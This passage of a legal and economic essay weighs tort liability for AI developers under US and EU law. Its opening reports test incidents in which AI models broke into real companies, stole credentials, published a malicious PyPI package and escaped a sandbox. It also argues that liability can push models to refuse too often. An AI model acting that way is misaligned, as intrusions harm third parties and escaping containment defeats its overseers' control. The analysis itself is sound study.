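- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's. It extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
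- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- **An internal research model** scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the system was real.
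- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

These were rare events. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

On Ramakrishnan's analysis, products liability would cover none of them, because Anthropic had not supplied the models commercially. It was running them itself in tests of a kind it carries out before release. The victims wouldn't need to have been customers. A pedestrian can sue the maker of a car with defective brakes, but that maker has put the car on sale. Mythos 5 did distribute the malicious package, but nobody supplied that commercially either. If the same model did the same thing for a paying customer a month later, the victim could at least try a products claim.

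A negligence claim would start from a strong position, because the plaintiff could cite most of the precautions that Anthropic itself said could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. They were checking every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the logs live and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly. Anthropic also thought the models probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompts had specified which systems were in scope.

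Anthropic also changed its account of the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and behaved recklessly, and that its earlier safety reports had described milder forms of both. These conclusions make the danger look more foreseeable, which helps a negligence claim. They also make the fault look more like a design defect, which products liability law is meant to cover, but at this stage there is no commercial supply to support such a claim.

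The type of harm may be a bigger difficulty for the victims. They lost control of data and credentials, which may count as purely financial loss, for which the duty of care is narrow. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen that duty where a model causes such loss by acting in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. Breaking into a company's database surely qualifies. Until courts accept his proposal, a company harmed this way could fail on both routes.

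Two other incidents show how the question of negligence depends on the facts. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic contrasts this with its own incident, in which the models had an open connection. It is harder to call a developer careless for missing a flaw that nobody knew about than for leaving a connection open, although a jury might still ask why the isolation depended on a single barrier, if it did. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's own testing, where it had internet access by design (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). This resembles Ramakrishnan's case of private testing access, except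 that no thief was involved. A court would have to consider the tester's precautions as well as the developer's.

Anthropic ran these tests without the cybersecurity safeguards it puts on released models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It later concluded that the safeguards on one released model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. So a model may be most dangerous per run before it is released and labeled, and before products liability can apply.

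### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles by legislation much of what American courts are still debating. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault when a defective product kills or injures someone, including by medically recognised psychological harm, or damages certain property or data. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from 9 December. The 1985 rules still govern products placed on the market earlier. But a substantial modification delivered by an update counts as a new supply, so a chatbot launched in November 2026 could come under the new rules if a later update changed it substantially.

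**Software.** Article 4 lists software as a product. According to the recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide courts in reading the articles, this includes AI systems, whether the software is on the user's device or in the cloud. Brindle's hosted chatbot is therefore a product. "Information" is not, so Brindle could still argue that the paracetamol answer is information, like the newspaper's advice about horseradish. The subscriber would reply that, under the Directive, software can cause damage "through its execution", and that a chatbot executes by writing answers. Under the recitals, manufacturers are also liable for harm from a product designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour.

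The Directive does not mention model weights. Its recitals exclude "mere source code" and the contents of digital files, and a developer might argue that weights are similar to either. However, a product's components may be intangible, and the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the company that built it into a product. A user injured by another company's app could try to hold the developer of the app's model weights liable on that basis.

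Making a product available means supplying it for distribution, consumption or use as part of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays. This definition is close to section 20(b). A free public preview from a company with something to sell would normally meet it.

The Directive goes further than American law on internal use. Its definition of a manufacturer includes someone who makes a product "for their own use", and "putting into service" covers the first commercial use in the EU of a product not yet placed on the market. Read literally, this could cover Ramakrishnan's sales agent, whose developer would have used it commercially without releasing it. Lawmakers had products such as lifts and medical devices in mind, and a court would also have to decide whether a model running on American servers and talking to people in Germany is in use "in the Union". Still, the lack of a release would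 not by itself exempt the developer.

The Directive does not make a developer liable for stolen weights. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and the recitals mention products that leave the manufacturing process against the maker's will. The companies hacked during the Claude tests could not get compensation either, even if they were European, because only natural persons can claim. The Directive also excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes and to any data used for such purposes.

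Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading software to an open repository does not by itself make the supply commercial, and supply by a non-profit organisation usually isn't commercial either. Supply is commercial if the developer charges a price, or if it takes users' personal data in exchange and uses the data for anything other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. If a company later builds the excluded software into its own commercial product, the company, not the original developer, is liable for the software's defects.

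A for-profit developer that gives away weights to sell hosting falls between these examples. It charges no price and takes no data, but the release is part of its business. The release may also fail the other half of the test. The Directive's exclusion is meant for openly shared source code, under licences that let anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software. A "research use only" licence restricts what people may do, so a developer that adds those words to look less commercial could lose the exclusion.

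Under the **development-risk defence**, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew. Brindle had run half of its planned tests. If the other half would have revealed the dosing error, the defence fails, whether or not Brindle called the chatbot a research preview.

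The relevant period includes the time the product is within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer that hosts its model therefore seems to have a harder time using the defence than a carmaker. If researchers publish a new way of finding a hidden flaw in March, the developer will struggle to call the flaw undiscoverable in June. The defence might still help with behaviour that no known test would have revealed, though using it that way would be in tension with the recital about unexpected behaviour.

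Countries may depart from this defence. According to a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A developer could therefore be liable in Finland for an undiscoverable flaw but not be liable for the same flaw in Germany.

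The Directive gives labels a small role. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, and a court assessing this must consider how the company presented the product, including its labelling. But under the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Article 15 bars contract terms that limit or exclude liability to the injured person, and national laws may not cap that liability. A manufacturer also cannot pay less because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

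**Proof.** The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but some rules make this easier. Once her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Brindle's records of the tests it skipped would be an obvious request. If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

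**National law.** Each of the 27 member states must write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. With under four months to go, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

Germany has since modernised its product liability law. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, gave 8 October as the date of the parliamentary vote, and *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release welcoming the law, reported that it passed that week. Nicolas (2026) explains in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not put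 a bill before parliament on 4 December.

Delay matters because a private person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If Brindle's subscriber lives in Vienna, she may have to rely on Austria's existing law, which Austrian courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as the wording allows.

The Directive also leaves claims based on carelessness to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how incidents with AI agents have revived the debate, including over who should be responsible for harm during testing and before commercial deployment. In late October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were divided over bringing liability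 rules back.

### Research and open models under the EU AI Act

Under the Directive, breaking a mandatory safety rule, such as one in the AI Act, can create a presumption that a product is defective, so a release that falls outside the Act may also be harder to challenge in court. European and national authorities began enforcing the Act's rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), but not all of the Act's duties apply yet.

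Besides the exclusion for models with the "sole purpose" of scientific research, Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. The exemption applies whether the developer is a university or a company seeking profit. It ends when the developer first supplies the model, paid or free, for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The Directive's test is almost the same. A public "research preview" from a commercial developer would normally end the exemption.

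Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, even before release. It is hard to classify a test that was supposed to be simulated but accidentally reached the internet, as in the Claude incidents, because the developer did not plan a real-world test but also did not keep the model in a laboratory.

Models used purely internally can also be exempt from the duties for general-purpose models, which are models that can do many kinds of task. Recital 97 describes internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This includes using a model to tidy up a company's internal documents, but probably not using one to persuade members of the public to buy subscriptions.

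Developers of open-source general-purpose models are exempt from preparing the technical documentation that authorities can request and the information pack for companies building on the model. They still need a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of the training content. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that allows people to use, modify and distribute it.

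The lighter regime does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The regime also excludes models that the developer makes money from, for example by charging for support that people need to use them. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines do not count a licence as open source if it allows only research or non-commercial use, so here too a developer can lose an exemption by limiting a model to research.

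### "Deploy" in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Neither lets an injured person sue for a violation. Both laws use the word "deploy" rather than "sell", so price and commercial motive are irrelevant.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. Making the model available for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating it does not count as deployment, so a developer can give a copy to a safety laboratory for evaluation without deploying it. Posting the weights for anyone to download normally counts as deployment, even if the developer is a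 charity.

"Primary" is a looser word than the AI Act's "sole". Google has described its experimental models as a way to gather feedback, and any developer can truthfully say that it learns from early users. If a million people use a preview for their homework while the developer studies the results, a regulator would have to decide which purpose is primary. The number of users, the price, the terms of use and internal emails would all be evidence.

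SB 53's duty over internal use, by contrast, applies without any deployment, so calling a model unfinished does not remove it.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined deployment more broadly. It included using a model or making it foreseeably available to others, with exceptions for training, developing or evaluating a model and for complying with the law. Under this definition, Ramakrishnan's sales agent would have counted as deployed from its first day on the message boards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that bring it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

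### Liability bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would create a federal products liability claim for harm from AI systems. It would cover a broad range of software that makes or supports predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would largely settle whether such software is a product. Its definition of a developer covers activities such as designing, coding, producing or substantially modifying a system, and does not require a sale. Separate provisions cover deployers, the companies or people who use or operate the systems. The bill would also restrict contract terms that limit developers' liability to deployers.

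A release label would matter little under such a law, because a company that coded a model has done so whether it calls the result a product or an experiment. Harder questions would be who caused the harm and whether the developer took reasonable care in designing the system, which is the standard for the bill's main design claim.

Congress has not enacted a duty of care for chatbot developers. On 30 November 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) was still urging lawmakers to impose one, and noted that no federal law specifically requires these companies to test for harm to children.

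More recently, several senators from both parties have sought civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models that others misuse or that carry out cyberattacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Whether such a law would have covered the Claude incidents depends mainly on how it treated a model that its maker was only testing. Other proposals would give developers some protection from lawsuits in return for disclosing risks.

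### Which tests a developer can satisfy by wording

Suppose Brindle replaces its $20 chatbot with a free one, built on a model large enough for California's law to apply. On its website, Brindle calls the new chatbot a "research preview" and states that its primary purpose is evaluation. The terms forbid commercial use. Anyone in America or Europe can sign up, and 300,000 people do. Every answer has a button beside it for joining the waiting list for a paid version.

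| Rule | What the rule looks at | Do Brindle's words satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own promise to publish test results for "full releases" | Label | Yes |
| SB 53's exception for development and evaluation | Primary purpose | Perhaps, until a regulator looks at the facts |
| AI Act exclusion for scientific research | Sole purpose | No, because the waiting list shows another purpose |
| Restatement section 20(b) | Commercial character | No, because the free version promotes the paid one |
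| EU Product Liability Directive | Commercial character of the supply or first use | No, for the same reason |
| AI Act exemption for research before release | Whether the model has reached the market | No, because the public can use it |
| AI LEAD Act, if enacted | Whether Brindle built the system | No |

Only the company's own promise depends on the label; none of the laws in the table does, although a label may serve as evidence of purpose. Purpose is therefore the weak point, because Brindle controls what it writes about its reasons, and an outsider may need its internal documents to prove that the reasons were different.

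To escape the other tests, Brindle would have to change what it does. It could take down the waiting list and drop its plans to sell. That would weaken the case that the release was commercial, but Brindle would lose the customers it built the chatbot to win. Or it could limit access to 20 vetted testers, which would probably satisfy SB 53 as well and would reduce the number of people able to ask the chatbot about paracetamol from 300,000 to 20.

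## How strict liability and negligence affect spending on care

A developer that manages to change its legal position still has to decide whether to spend less on safety. The standard economic account of that decision, *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), separates two choices that a liability rule can influence. For an AI developer, the care level is how much it spends on testing, filters and safety training for a given release, and the activity level is how many models it releases and how widely people use them.

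### How much to spend on one release

Suppose a developer spends x dollars on care, and H(x) is the expected harm from the release, also in dollars. More care reduces expected harm, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The total cost to society, x + H(x), is lowest when one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Economists call that amount of care efficient.

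Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm. Its own cost is x + H(x), the same as society's, so it chooses efficient care.

Under negligence, the developer pays for harm only if it took less than "due care", the amount that a court considers reasonable. Suppose the court sets due care at the efficient level. A developer that complies pays only for its care, while one that spends less pays for its care plus the harm, x + H(x). Even the lowest possible value of that sum is more than the cost of complying, so the developer complies, and care is the same under both rules.

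For example, a release might cause a single loss of 1,000 (all figures are in millions of dollars) with probability 0.1·e^(−x/10), where x is the developer's spending on care. The chance of the loss is 10% if the developer spends nothing, and the expected harm is 100·e^(−x/10). Each extra million spent on care reduces the expected harm by 10·e^(−x/10), which equals one million when x is 10·ln 10, or about 23.0. At that level of spending, the chance of the loss is 1% and the expected harm is 10.

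The result holds only if courts measure care and harm accurately, lawsuits cost nothing and the developer can pay.

### How much to release

The two rules differ in who bears the remaining harm of 10. Under strict liability, the release costs the developer 33.0, which is 23.0 for care plus 10 in expected compensation. Under negligence, it costs the developer only the 23.0 for care, because a careful developer owes no compensation and the victims bear the harm.

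If the release would earn 28 before these costs, the developer would release the model under negligence but not under strict liability. If that 28 is the total benefit to society, withholding the model is right, because releasing it costs society 33. Shavell gives the example of taxis. Under negligence, careful drivers charge fares that leave out the cost of harm to pedestrians, so people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares include that cost.

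A court can partly make up for this by requiring more than the efficient level of care, which makes the activity less profitable. In the example, it could require up to 33.0. If it required more, the developer would rather spend 23.0 and pay for the harm.

A chatbot's subscribers are in a different position from the strangers it injures, as taxi passengers are from pedestrians, because subscribers choose how much to buy. Under negligence, customers who know the risk treat it as part of the price and buy the right amount, but those who underestimate it buy too much. Under strict liability, customers buy the right amount whatever they believe about the risk, because they expect compensation. Shavell makes an exception for death, which money can't compensate for.

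If sellers face no liability, they have a financial reason to spend on care only when customers know how dangerous each seller is. Diners might know how often restaurants in general poison people, but a restaurant that cleans its kitchen can't charge more for it if nobody can tell. An "experimental" label has much the same weakness, because users learn something from it about a class of models but very little about whether Brindle's model is worse than its rivals'.

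Users also choose how much to use a product. Someone who expects full compensation for lawnmower injuries has no financial reason to mow less often, nor does a subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee for a chatbot have one to use it less. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can lead both the injurer and the victim to choose the right level of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss, and they can't both do so.

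### Developers that cannot pay

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it may cause. Suppose the developer in the example has assets of 400. Under strict liability it would lose 400 in a disaster that costs other people 1,000, so its expected liability is only 40·e^(−x/10). It spends 13.9 on care, and expected harm rises to 25.

Negligence gives the developer a stronger incentive to take care here. If due care costs 23.0, the developer complies, because its best alternative is to spend 13.9 on care and face an expected bill of 10, for a total of 23.9. Taking due care removes the whole bill under negligence, whereas extra care under strict liability only makes the bill less likely.

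The advantage disappears suddenly when a developer's assets fall below about 368. Carelessness costs a developer less as its assets shrink, and below that level it costs less than complying, so care drops from 23.0 to about 13.0. If a court raised its standard for such a developer, the developer would not take more care.

### What a label could change

A release label could affect this calculation in four ways, and they have very different consequences.

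Labeling a model a research release could move it from strict liability to negligence. If the court is accurate and the developer is solvent, spending on care stays at 23.0 and only the number of releases changes.

A research label could lower the standard of due care, because a jury might expect less testing of something called a research preview. If courts accepted spending of 15 as due care, the developer would spend 15 and have no legal reason to spend more.

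A research label could reduce the share of harm that the developer pays for. Victims may not sue because they think the word "experimental" means they have no claim, or because they can't prove what went wrong. If the developer bears a share of 0.3, it spends 11.0 million on care and expected harm rises to 33.3 million. At a share of 0.1 it spends nothing, because the first million spent would prevent almost ten million of harm but save the developer less than one million.

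Finally, a label could lead users to check important answers. If checking halves the expected harm at every level of spending, the developer needs to spend only 16.1 to bring that harm down to 10. Society gains if the checking costs users less than the 6.9 that the developer saves. But if the developer cuts its spending to 16.1 and users ignore the label, expected harm is 20.

| What the label does | Spending on care | Expected harm |
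|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0 | 10.0 |
| Moves the release from strict liability to negligence | 23.0 | 10.0 per release, with more releases |
| Lowers due care to 15 | 15.0 | 22.3 |
| Cuts the developer's share of the harm to 0.3 | 11.0 | 33.3 |
| Cuts that share to 0.1 | 0 | 100.0 |
| Makes users check, which halves the harm | 16.1 | 10.0 |
| Leads the developer to expect checks that never happen | 16.1 | 20.0 |

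The share of the harm that the developer pays for matters most in this example, and its effect depends on the liability rule. A developer that pays for half the harm spends 16.1 on care under strict liability. Under negligence with due care at 23.0, it still spends 23.0, and would keep doing so until its share fell to about 0.37. A label that moved the release from strict liability to negligence could therefore increase spending on care if victims were already recovering only half their losses.

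### Why product status may change little

In the United States, the first of the four routes makes less difference than it appears to, because the risk-utility test for design defects is close to negligence. If the developer in the example has spent 15 million, another million would prevent 2.2 million of expected harm, so a jury should find the design defective. If it has spent 23.0 million, another million would prevent only one million of expected harm, and the jury should find no defect. The victims then bear the remaining 10 million of expected harm, as they would under negligence.

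The consumer-expectations test is stricter in principle, but Ramakrishnan cites research showing that courts mostly use it when the accident itself suggests carelessness. In such cases, juries can often infer carelessness from the accident alone under negligence too.

Strict liability and negligence still differ in what the victim must prove. Under California's standard jury instruction on design defects, once the victim shows that the design was a substantial factor in her injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. In a negligence case, she must prove that the company was careless. Treating an AI model as a product could therefore raise the share of harm that victims recover, even if the standard of care stayed the same.

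Strict liability and negligence differ more under the EU Product Liability Directive, which sets the standard at the safety the public is entitled to expect. But the label on a model rarely changes whether the Directive applies.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks negligence is too weak for the most advanced models. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers expose other people to risks without paying for them. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares building the most advanced models to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law already holds people strictly liable for these activities because they are uncommon and stay dangerous even when people are careful.

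A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would similarly make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, while leaving negligence and products liability in place. It would also ban forced arbitration and liability waivers, and give victims six years to sue after discovering the injury. In terms of the example, these last two provisions would raise the share of harm that the developer pays for, and they might affect care more than the change to strict liability does.

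Weil develops the argument about care and activity in a July 2026 manuscript, which Ramakrishnan quotes. A defendant is negligent only if it failed to take a precaution it should have taken. Some models may do harm in ways that "current science cannot predict or prevent", and for that harm no such precaution exists. The remaining harm of 10 in the example is of this kind.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court took this view of medicines in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), saying that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Judges excuse a truck driver who takes a longer route for the scenery because people accept that sort of risk from driving, but Ramakrishnan doubts that they would extend the same tolerance to a model that steals or encourages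 a child's suicide. He also found no AI developer that had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead argue that they took reasonable precautions.

This is a good answer for models that nobody should have released. It is less convincing for the release in the example, which earns 28 and costs society 33. To find that release negligent, a jury would need good estimates of the developer's earnings, its safety costs and a 1% chance of disaster. A jury would probably not find a developer negligent for releasing a model that is only slightly too dangerous to release. Under strict liability, the developer compares the earnings and costs itself, with better information.

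### Disasters too large to pay for

Strict liability fails in the example when the developer can't pay. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil (2024) proposes punitive damages as a remedy and identifies two gaps in current law, which requires victims to prove negligence and allows punitive damages only in limited circumstances. If a disaster would bankrupt the company, courts should charge it for the risk beforehand, when a smaller accident reveals that risk.

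For the developer with assets of 400, suppose the flaws that could cause the disaster also cause small accidents, which are three times as likely as the disaster at any level of care. If courts add 200 in punitive damages to each small accident, the developer's expected payment rises by 60·e^(−x/10). This equals the part of the expected harm from the disaster that the developer couldn't pay for, so care returns to 23.0.

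This depends on courts knowing which small accidents are related to a possible disaster, and how closely. The law would also have to change, because American courts normally reserve punitive damages for outrageous or reckless conduct, and a developer can have a small accident despite taking due care.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) also discusses requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that covered the full 1,000 would restore the incentive too, if it could tell which developers were careful and charged them less.

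Ramakrishnan sees the judgment-proof problem as a reason to prefer negligence. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion of damage. The chance of that damage is 2% without precautions, and the developer can choose one of three safety programmes. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures, and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's total under strict liability | Total cost to society |
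|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic programme. Under negligence, it picks the advanced programme if a court treats that programme as due care, because complying costs the developer 50 and failing to comply costs it 60.

But on these figures, negligence would not give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, although Ramakrishnan thinks it would. Even if the developer chose the basic programme and lost every lawsuit, it would expect to pay only 60, compared with 200 for the comprehensive one. Neither rule would lead the developer to adopt the comprehensive programme, even though that would be better for society.

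Ramakrishnan's argument also depends on how courts treat causation. A victim normally has to show that proper care by the defendant would have prevented the injury. Weil thinks this makes negligence claims against AI developers hard to win because the models are so opaque. A victim may prove that the developer skipped some tests but be unable to show that those tests would have found the fault. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court upheld a finding of causation because the careless act had made that type of accident more likely, and that type of accident then happened.

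Negligence needs this leniency to outperform strict liability when the developer can't pay. The developer with assets of 400 can spend 13.9 and be careless, which leaves a 2.5% chance of disaster. Due care would have reduced that chance to 1%, so ten of every 25 disasters would have happened anyway. If courts could identify and excuse those ten, the expected bill would fall from 10 to 6, and the total cost of carelessness would fall from 23.9 to 19.9. The developer would then no longer pay 23.0 to comply, and would spend 13.9 on care, the same as under strict liability.

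Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that better testing might save the company from ruin, whereas under strict liability they can only say that it makes ruin less likely.

### Benefits that developers do not capture

Ramakrishnan's other main argument is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose the release that earns 28 also brings users and the public another 20 that the developer can't charge for. Society gains 48 and loses 33, so the release should go ahead. But under strict liability the developer would bear the full 33 and earn only 28, so it wouldn't release the model.

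The same problem affects which questions a developer lets its model answer. In Ramakrishnan's example, which is close to Brindle's, a developer has to decide how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves, it has good reason to make the model refuse far too often. People who needed the information lose out, but this barely affects the developer. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

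One reply is that a business that can't pay for the damage it does should close. An English judge applied this reasoning to the owner of a dangerous machine in 1880. Ramakrishnan answers that liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market.

In another reply, Shavell and Weil propose keeping strict liability and subsidising activities that benefit the public. In the example, a subsidy of 20 would make the release worthwhile for the developer. It wouldn't stop the model from refusing risky questions, as Ramakrishnan points out, because even a heavily subsidised developer saves money each time its model declines one. The government would have to subsidise particular kinds of answer, and it is hard to see how it would do that.

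Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger than Weil's for everyday questions. But Weil wants strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous models, where the possible harm is much larger and refusals might be welcome. Ramakrishnan objects that nobody can clearly define which models those are. Attacking a power grid without human help is surely an abnormally dangerous ability, while finding flaws in simple code is not. Finding flaws in complicated code is somewhere in between, and defenders need that ability as much as attackers do. He also notes that the Third Restatement excludes activities in common use, so the doctrine would fit less well as more developers built such models.

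The two are closer than their conclusions suggest. Ramakrishnan is open to strict products liability for flagrant malfunctions, such as a chatbot that endorses a psychotic user's delusions, because such a malfunction is strong evidence of carelessness. They still disagree about models that cause great harm even though their developers took every reasonable precaution.

### "The Uneasy Case for Product Liability"

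Shavell's 1980 model assumed that the legal system costs nothing to run. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) dropped that assumption and concluded that products liability is often not worth having.

They cite studies showing that for every dollar victims receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. In the example, victims receive an expected 10 per release under strict liability, so legal costs would be at least another 10. In return, strict liability discourages releases worth between 23 and 33.

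Polinsky and Shavell also argue that the benefits of liability are smaller than people assume. Companies already lose sales when their products hurt customers, regulators set safety standards for many goods, and insurance covers many victims. Liability should get credit only for the safety and compensation it adds to these protections, and Polinsky and Shavell expect it to add little of either for widely sold products. They mention studies of a few such products that found no measurable safety gain from liability.

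Their argument is much weaker when the victims are not the company's customers. A pizza parlour loses business if its pizzas make people ill, but not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. An AI developer whose model breaks into another company's systems has likewise harmed someone other than its customers.

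Polinsky and Shavell's argument seems to fit injured subscribers better, because they are customers. But it depends on customers noticing the danger and on regulators controlling it. Chatbot users can seldom compare the safety of rival models, and Ramakrishnan calls the regulation of these models before release "anemic". Chatbots are therefore not comparable to cars or medicines just because they are widely sold.

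Polinsky and Shavell suggest that courts consider whether consumers are likely to know about a product's risk. Under that approach, a label that users understood could directly reduce a developer's liability, so it would matter more than it does under existing law.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) answer that products liability is more than a clumsy form of regulation or insurance, because it allows an injured person to hold the company that wronged her to account. They think a comparison of costs and benefits leaves this out. They also think the evidence that liability adds little safety is far too weak to support the conclusion. If the first objection is right, a developer that used a label to escape a valid claim would deprive the victim of something she was entitled to, even if it still spent 23.0 on care.

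### Developers and the companies that build on their models

In all these models, a single company makes the product and is liable for the harm it causes. In practice, one developer often supplies many downstream developers, and several of them may affect how safe the final product is.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models such a supply chain. A provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safer. It then negotiates fees with firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer-service chatbot. Each firm may add its own safety training before the firms compete for customers. In the main version, only these firms pay for accidents.

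The provider still has a reason to invest, because firms will pay more for a safer model. But it may invest too little, since bargaining gives it only part of the value its safety work creates. The downstream firms tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each tries to outdo the others.

An extension makes the provider liable as well. Liability makes accidents more expensive for the provider, so preventing them is worth more, but it also makes the business less profitable, which gives the provider less reason to invest in it.

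Total safety spending rises and falls with the product of the margin on each unit of output and the accident cost that safety work could remove. Suppose the margin is 50 cents and the removable cost is 1 cent, so the product is 50. New liability adds 5 cents of cost that no safety work can prevent, which cuts the margin to 45 cents. If it also adds half a cent of removable cost, the product is 45 × 1.5, or 67.5, and safety spending goes up. If it adds only a twentieth of a cent, the product is 47.25 and spending goes down. Liability for harm that a developer can't prevent may therefore reduce its spending on care, which supports Ramakrishnan's concern about strict liability.

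Tsoy also considers a regulator that divides the existing liability differently without adding to it. Safety spending doesn't change, because the provider recovers its share through higher fees. The Future of Life Institute's bill would void contracts that force others to cover a developer's liability, but in this model the developer could raise its price instead.

By the same reasoning, a "developer-only" label that moved liability to downstream firms would change only the fees. This holds only if the firms can pay damages. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that no firm goes bankrupt. If Brindle moved its liability to a two-person start-up with $100,000 in the bank, the start-up could not pay for a serious injury, so it would have no reason to pay Brindle for safety work that might prevent one.

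## What evidence shows about liability, safety and innovation

Economists have tested parts of this theory in industries where a new law or a wave of lawsuits suddenly changed who paid for injuries. The best studies cover small aircraft and medical implants, and an older one compares research budgets across manufacturing. Only the aircraft studies count accidents. None of the studies directly measures how much a company spends to make a given product safer, so they apply to AI developers only by analogy.

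### Small aircraft after 1994

American manufacturers shipped 17,811 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to the economist Viscusi. One reason for the decline was that crash victims could sue over any plane a company had ever made, and thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended products liability claims against the makers of planes with fewer than 20 seats once a plane was 18 years old.

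When liability changes, manufacturers and customers normally both adjust, so it is hard to tell whose behaviour changed the accident rate. Here, the manufacturers had settled each plane's design at least 18 years before it passed the age limit. If accidents became rarer after that point, the change almost certainly came from owners and pilots.

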